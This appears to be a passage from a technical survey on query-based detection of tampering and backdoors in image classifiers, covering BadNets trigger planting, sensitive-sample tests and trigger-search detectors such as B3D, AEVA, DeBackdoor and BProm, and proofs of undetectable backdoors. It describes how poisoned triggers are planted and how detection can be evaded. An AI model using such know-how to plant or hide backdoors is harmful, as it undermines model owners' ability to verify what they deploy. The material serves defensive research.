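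Weight-perturbation images again detected tampering better than ordinary images. At the lowest threshold, 0.00001, neither kind detected anything. At the next threshold, only the weight-perturbation images did. At all higher thresholds, both kinds detected the change, but the weight-perturbation images always had a higher flip rate, up to 15 times higher on VGG19. Both kinds changed label less often on ResNet50 than on the other networks. DenseNet121 was unusually sensitive to the tampering, and even ordinary images changed label fairly often on it.

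Le Merrer and Trédan didn't test the two methods that did best on digits, random black-and-white images and boundary adversarial images, on the large networks. They also didn't test quantisation, fine-tuning, watermarking or backdoors on those networks.

The large networks were probably trained to recognise everyday objects rather than faces, although they were tested on photographs of faces. The reported size of VGG16, 138,357,544 weights, exactly matches the standard version, which has 1,000 output classes and is usually trained on the everyday objects in ImageNet. A version with one output for each of the 8,631 people in VGGFace2's training set would have about 170 million weights. If the networks were object classifiers, their confidence on faces would often be low, and the "ordinary" images would lie closer to decision boundaries than the images such networks normally receive. The comparison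 still shows that selecting images helps, but the size of the advantage may differ for an owner who starts from suitable images.

### What digits can show about larger models

MNIST is useful for testing whether a method works at all, because experiments are quick and a researcher can make thousands of tampered copies of a network. It is much less useful for predicting how many queries the owner of a large network will need. The table compares an MNIST classifier with one that sorts colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes.

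| | MNIST classifier | Large photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness values per image | 784 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of classes that could share a boundary | 45 | 499,500 |
| Pixels covered by each cell of a 7 by 7 grid | 16 | 1,024 |

The compression in the NeuralBO experiment doesn't scale well to large images. Each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels of a digit image, about the width of a thick pen stroke, so the grid can still form crude digits. On a large photograph, a cell in the same grid covers 32 by 32 pixels and can hide an eye or a wheel. Keeping the cells at 4 by 4 pixels would require 9,408 variables for a colour image, far more than the 100 dimensions in which Phan-Trong and colleagues tested their search. An owner would need another kind of compression, and the digit results don't show how well the search would work with it.

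Digits may also exaggerate the benefit of choosing images carefully. Le Merrer and Trédan's three networks misread only 68 to 151 of the 10,000 test images, so not many ordinary images can lie near a boundary. On harder tasks, networks are less certain and ordinary images reveal more tampering. Hoque and colleagues found that quantisation changed the labels of 21% of ordinary images on their networks, whereas it changed none of 100 on two of the three digit networks. They may have quantised more severely, which could explain part of the difference.

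Images near decision boundaries also seem to make good tests for larger networks. Bai and colleagues tested IBSF, which looks for ties between K classes, on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. When K was large enough, they detected every tampered model with five images, for all six kinds of tampering they tried. In a paper on SDBF, a later method, they likewise conclude that earlier boundary methods clearly outperform those that maximise a gradient-based sensitivity score, the kind of score NeuralBO maximised on digits.

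The time needed to compute the score is a smaller obstacle for large networks than their size suggests. In the IBSF experiments, gradient ascent took 73 seconds to produce a sensitive sample for a DenseNet with 8 million weights and 193 seconds for a vision transformer with 306.5 million. The transformer was 38 times as large but took less than three times as long. IBSF needed 8.4 seconds per image on the transformer, so the owner of a large network has time to produce many boundary images.

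Language models have less in common with the digit classifiers. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, propose an entropy-based method for detecting tampering with large language models that users can reach only through an online interface. These models take text, which is made of discrete symbols, so an owner can't move an input smoothly towards a boundary by adjusting brightness values. They also produce a sequence of words instead of one of ten labels, so flip rates for digit labels don't translate directly into detection rates for their answers.

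## Whether the tests reveal a planted backdoor

Whether the tests can reveal a backdoor depends on when the attacker planted it. If that was after the owner handed over the digit classifier, the owner still has a clean copy to compare with the deployed model. If the backdoor was already there when the owner recorded the reference answers, both copies contain it, so comparing them won't reveal it.

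### A backdoor added after handover

Backdoored digit classifiers can be almost as accurate as clean ones, or even slightly more so. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a convolutional network that read 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly. They checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in normal images, then used two triggers there, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. To plant a backdoor, they copied training images, added the trigger and a false label to each copy, and retrained the network with the copies included.

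In one attack, the single-pixel trigger made the network label one chosen digit as another. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of digits. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the baseline's, and in some cases 0.05 points below it. Someone checking accuracy on 1,000 clean images would see fewer than two extra mistakes in the worst case. With the trigger present, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. A second attack made the network label each digit as the next one, and it worked on more than 99% of images with the trigger.

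Comparing the network's labels with the clean copy's reveals slightly more than comparing their accuracy. In the second attack, the baseline misread 0.50% of clean images and the backdoored network misread 0.48%. Two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so at most 0.98% of the images changed label. The error rates for the individual digits imply that at least nine of the 10,000 test images changed label. An owner would therefore need between 300 and 3,300 ordinary images for a 95% chance of seeing a difference. The backdoors that Le Merrer and Trédan tested were easier to notice because they changed the labels of about 5% of ordinary images.

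Sensitive samples can detect side effects of the retraining, so the owner doesn't need to know the trigger. The weights that recognise the trigger also help to classify ordinary digits, and changing them moves decision boundaries for inputs without the trigger. These side effects may be small if the network can use largely separate weights for the two tasks. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their backdoored networks seemed to respond specifically to the trigger.

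He and colleagues tested this approach on VGG-Face, the face-recognition network they used to compare labels and probabilities. The attack they reproduced picks a few influential neurons and retrains the weights between them and the last layer until the trigger works. It succeeded on every image with the trigger. The test images didn't need to contain the trigger to reveal the backdoor. From top-1 labels alone, one selected sensitive sample detected it 94.1% of the time (the 5.93% miss rate given earlier), two 99.8% and three 100%. As with the traffic signs, these rates are weak evidence of how many different backdoors the test would catch, and this attack is a favourable case for the sensitivity score because it retrains the last layer.

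A backdoor that changes fewer weights might be harder to find. He et al. added random noise to some of the weights in a single-layer face classifier and detected more than 95% of the altered networks when only 1% of the weights had changed. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is large for neural network weights, and it wasn't designed to preserve the network's answers. An attacker who knew how the owner chose test images could retrain the network to keep its old answers on similar images. The VGG-Face experiment doesn't include such an attacker.

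### A backdoor that was there first

Gu and colleagues were mainly concerned with customers who pay someone else to train a network. If the trainer plants a backdoor, the customer's original model already contains it. The customer can generate sensitive samples from this model, upload the model to a host and check the host's answers without finding a difference. Both copies give the same wrong label even to an image with the trigger. The test is working correctly, because nobody has changed the weights since handover. It would raise an alarm only if somebody changed them, for example by removing the backdoor.

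Retraining the network for a new task may not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues planted one in a network for US traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. When the US network had no backdoor, the same trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

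Without a clean copy, the tester has to search for the backdoor directly and assume something about what backdoors look like. The search now runs on the suspect model and varies the trigger instead of the test image. The methods below are for testers who can only send queries, such as the broker with a sealed model.

For the simplest triggers, the tester could try every possibility. A single bright pixel can be in 784 places, so trying each place on one image of each digit takes 7,840 queries. But if the trigger is a black-and-white pattern within a 3 by 3 block, there are about 345,000 combinations of pattern and position, and the same check takes about 3.5 million queries. With larger patches or shades of grey, there are too many combinations to try them all.

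### Searching for the smallest trigger

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, look for the smallest patch that sends images to each class. Their method, B3D, describes a trigger by a mask m, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern p, which gives their new values. An image x with the trigger is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp,

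calculated separately for each pixel. For each class c, the method minimises

sum of loss(c, f(x′)) over a set of clean images + λ|m|,

where f(x′) is the suspect model's list of probabilities, |m| is the number of replaced pixels and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss is small when the patched images go to class c.

Making a clean digit classifier label most images as 8s takes a large patch, but a single pixel may be enough if the classifier has a backdoor. B3D therefore compares the patch sizes for all the classes and flags a class as suspicious if its patch is unusually small, for example less than a quarter of the median size.

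The mask consists of zeros and ones, so the objective has no ordinary gradient with respect to it. B3D instead gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the mask. It draws 50 random masks, computes the objective for each, and estimates the direction of increase as the average of

objective × 2(m − q),

where q is the list of probabilities. Moving the other way makes a pixel more likely to be included if the masks containing it tended to score well. Another 50 random draws do the same for the pattern. Each step thus takes 100 evaluations of the objective, and each evaluation runs a batch of images through the model. With batches of 32 images, for example, 1,000 steps for each of ten classes would take 32 million queries.

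#### A comparison with gradients on almost the same objective

Dong and colleagues compared B3D with Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that uses gradients. On 200 CIFAR-10 networks, 150 of them backdoored, B3D correctly classified 97.5% as clean or backdoored, and Neural Cleanse 95.0%. B3D did better mainly on the 50 clean networks, where it raised two false alarms and Neural Cleanse raised eight.

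Neural Cleanse found smaller masks on average, so B3D's advantage doesn't show that its derivative-free search was better at minimising. But to use gradients, Neural Cleanse had to allow partly transparent masks. It sometimes found a faint mask spread over much of the image, which counted as small but looked nothing like a real trigger. B3D searched more slowly, but its objective was closer to what the tester wanted. Its advantage did not hold on another architecture, where Neural Cleanse classified 98.5% of networks correctly and B3D 97.0%.

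B3D's accuracy figure also counts a backdoored network as correctly identified when the method flags other classes as well as the true target. This happened with 12 of the 50 networks with single-pixel triggers. Dong and colleagues think that poisoning can create real backdoors for these other classes. They also found that the recovered trigger was often in a different position from the original, because the backdoor worked with the trigger in many positions.

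### Working from labels alone

B3D needs the model's probabilities. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, address the harder case in which the model returns only its top-1 label. They replace the mask and pattern with a single change μ, which the method adds to the image. For each class t it minimises

sum of loss(t, f(x + μ)) + λ‖μ‖₁,

where ‖μ‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes and favours changes to only a few pixels.

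The method can't compute the loss from labels, but it can estimate the loss's gradient near a decision boundary. It first moves an image towards images of class t until the image is close to the boundary, then tries many small random changes. On average, the changes that produce label t point into that class's region. Guo and colleagues use 200 samples to estimate the gradient.

If class t has a backdoor, much of μ tends to fall on the few pixels where the trigger goes, producing a sharp peak. A single image is unreliable, since in one CIFAR-10 experiment 47% of the peaks for a backdoored class were no higher than the highest peak for clean classes. If misses are independent across images, six images all miss the backdoor with probability 0.47⁶, about 1%. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak from several images for each class and looks for a class whose highest peak stands out.

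Large triggers spread the change over more pixels and lower the peak. AEVA became unreliable on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, when triggers reached 14 by 14 pixels. AEVA also needs most classes to be clean, because no backdoored class stands out when many have backdoors. Looking for an outlier is therefore the wrong approach for Gu and colleagues' attack, which affects all ten digits by turning each into the next one.

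### Judging each trigger by how often it works

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger that works on nearly every image and treats finding one as evidence of a backdoor, rather than comparing classes. The natural objective is the attack success rate, the share of images that the trigger sends to the target class, but with 32 images this rate can change only in steps of 1/32. A trigger with three of the four correct pixels may not change any label, so the rate gives no indication that the search is close.

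DeBackdoor smooths the success rate by averaging

1 / (1 + exp(−λδ))

over the images, where δ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. A trigger can now improve its score without changing a label. Popovic and colleagues recommend λ = 0.6. With that value, however, the formula can't exceed 65% if δ is a difference between probabilities, and they report scores above 99%. They may have used the scores before softmax, so anyone repeating the method should check this first.

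The optimiser is simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly changes a pixel, the position or the shape. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse trigger so that it can escape a local optimum, but becomes less likely to do so as the search proceeds. In some cases, simulated annealing is guaranteed to reach the best solution given enough steps, but the 10,000 used here may not be enough.

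With 32 images per step, those 10,000 steps take about 320,000 queries for each target class, or 3.2 million for ten digits. On a local graphics card, running them on a digit network takes about 16 seconds per class. On a host that charges for each query, this could be too expensive. A comparison with a clean copy may need only a few queries.

### Giving the suspect model a new task

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents BProm, which tests how easily the suspect model can be adapted to an unrelated task without changing its weights, rather than trying to reconstruct the trigger. BProm shrinks each image from the new task and surrounds it with a frame of adjustable pixels, called a visual prompt. It then searches for pixel values that minimise the classification error on that task.

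A backdoor should distort the model's internal arrangement of classes, because a trigger that can send any image to the target class makes that class's region border all the others. This should make the model harder to adapt to a new task. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy on the new task fell from 33% with one backdoored class to 24% with two and 23% with three.

Because the tester can only query the suspect model, BProm adjusts the frame with a derivative-free optimiser such as CMA-ES. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the frame may have thousands of values to adjust. For that many variables, CMA-ES by default tries about 28 candidate frames per generation. If the tester scores each one on 100 images, a generation takes about 2,800 queries.

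Accuracy on the new task also depends on the model and the task, so BProm doesn't use a fixed threshold. The tester trains about 20 small comparison models, half of them backdoored, and finds a frame for each. A separate classifier then learns to distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones by their output probabilities. The method requires some clean data from the original task, and training 20 comparison models of one common architecture took 4.8 hours.

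### How often the searches succeed

The table gives the main results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the model must return | Results |
|---|---|---|
| B3D | Probabilities | Correct on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 networks, 100% of traffic-sign networks and 96% of networks for ten ImageNet classes |
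| AEVA | Top-1 label | Identified 91.7 to 96.7% of backdoored networks and 95.4 to 99.2% of clean ones on three sets of photographs |
| DeBackdoor | Probabilities | AUROC of 0.9 for patch triggers on digits, and 1.0 for triggers blended into the whole digit |
| BProm | Probabilities | Average AUROC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on traffic signs |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the networks and attacks differ. BProm can also perform worse than its averages suggest. For one blended trigger on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 1.000 when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training images but only 0.607 at 5%, although the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time. With simple patch triggers, detection remained perfect even when only 0.2% of the images were poisoned. Huang and colleagues say that BProm has difficulty detecting backdoors that make the network misclassify each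 class as a different one.

#### Digits that a patch can rewrite

Digits are harder than photographs in one respect, because a trigger patch can be large enough to draw a different digit. The digit networks in DeBackdoor's main test had patch triggers of up to 10 by 10 pixels, which can cover a quarter of the area where the digit is drawn. Popovic and colleagues found that the triggers for clean networks clustered in the centre of the image, and whenever the method identified the wrong target class for a backdoored network, that class was 8, which is easy to make from other digits by adding strokes.

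Such a patch works on any competent digit classifier, so it isn't evidence of tampering. An owner with a trusted clean copy could try each recovered trigger on it and discard any that also work on the copy. Without a clean copy, the tester could limit the patch size or keep patches out of the centre, but would miss any backdoor whose trigger fell outside those limits.

On a second group of digit networks, DeBackdoor detected every patch backdoor with no false alarms, including backdoors that affect only one source digit, like those in Gu and colleagues' first attack. Neural Cleanse detected 83% of the patch backdoors that affect all digits but only 23% of those that affect one. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for competing methods from an earlier paper. A search that tests triggers on a mixture of digits can easily miss a backdoor that affects only 4s, because the trigger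 works on at most about a tenth of the images. DeBackdoor can search with images of one digit at a time, but covering all 90 pairs of source and target digits at 320,000 queries each would take almost 29 million queries.

The range of triggers searched matters as much as the optimiser. One attack, WaNet, slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. When DeBackdoor searched over possible warps, the best triggers scored an average of 99.9% on backdoored digit networks and 48.1% on clean ones. In Popovic and colleagues' tests, AEVA did little better than chance against WaNet, and B3D beat chance only on digits. But the tester has to include warps in the search, and DeBackdoor can miss a new kind of trigger if none of its search spaces contains anything similar.

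### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, for some backdoors no efficient query-based search can find an input on which the backdoored and clean networks differ. This holds even when the owner has a clean copy to compare against, so a better optimiser or sensitivity score would not help against such a backdoor.

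The theorem doesn't rule out detecting ordinary backdoors. Attacks like those of Gu and colleagues retrain the network on poisoned images, which doesn't guarantee that the decision boundaries stay where they were. The VGG-Face result shows that the side effects can be large enough to detect with one or two inputs. The theorem also applies only to queries, so an owner who can read the deployed file can still compare it with the original.

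It does rule out a general guarantee that a digit classifier has no backdoor if it passes every efficient query-based test.
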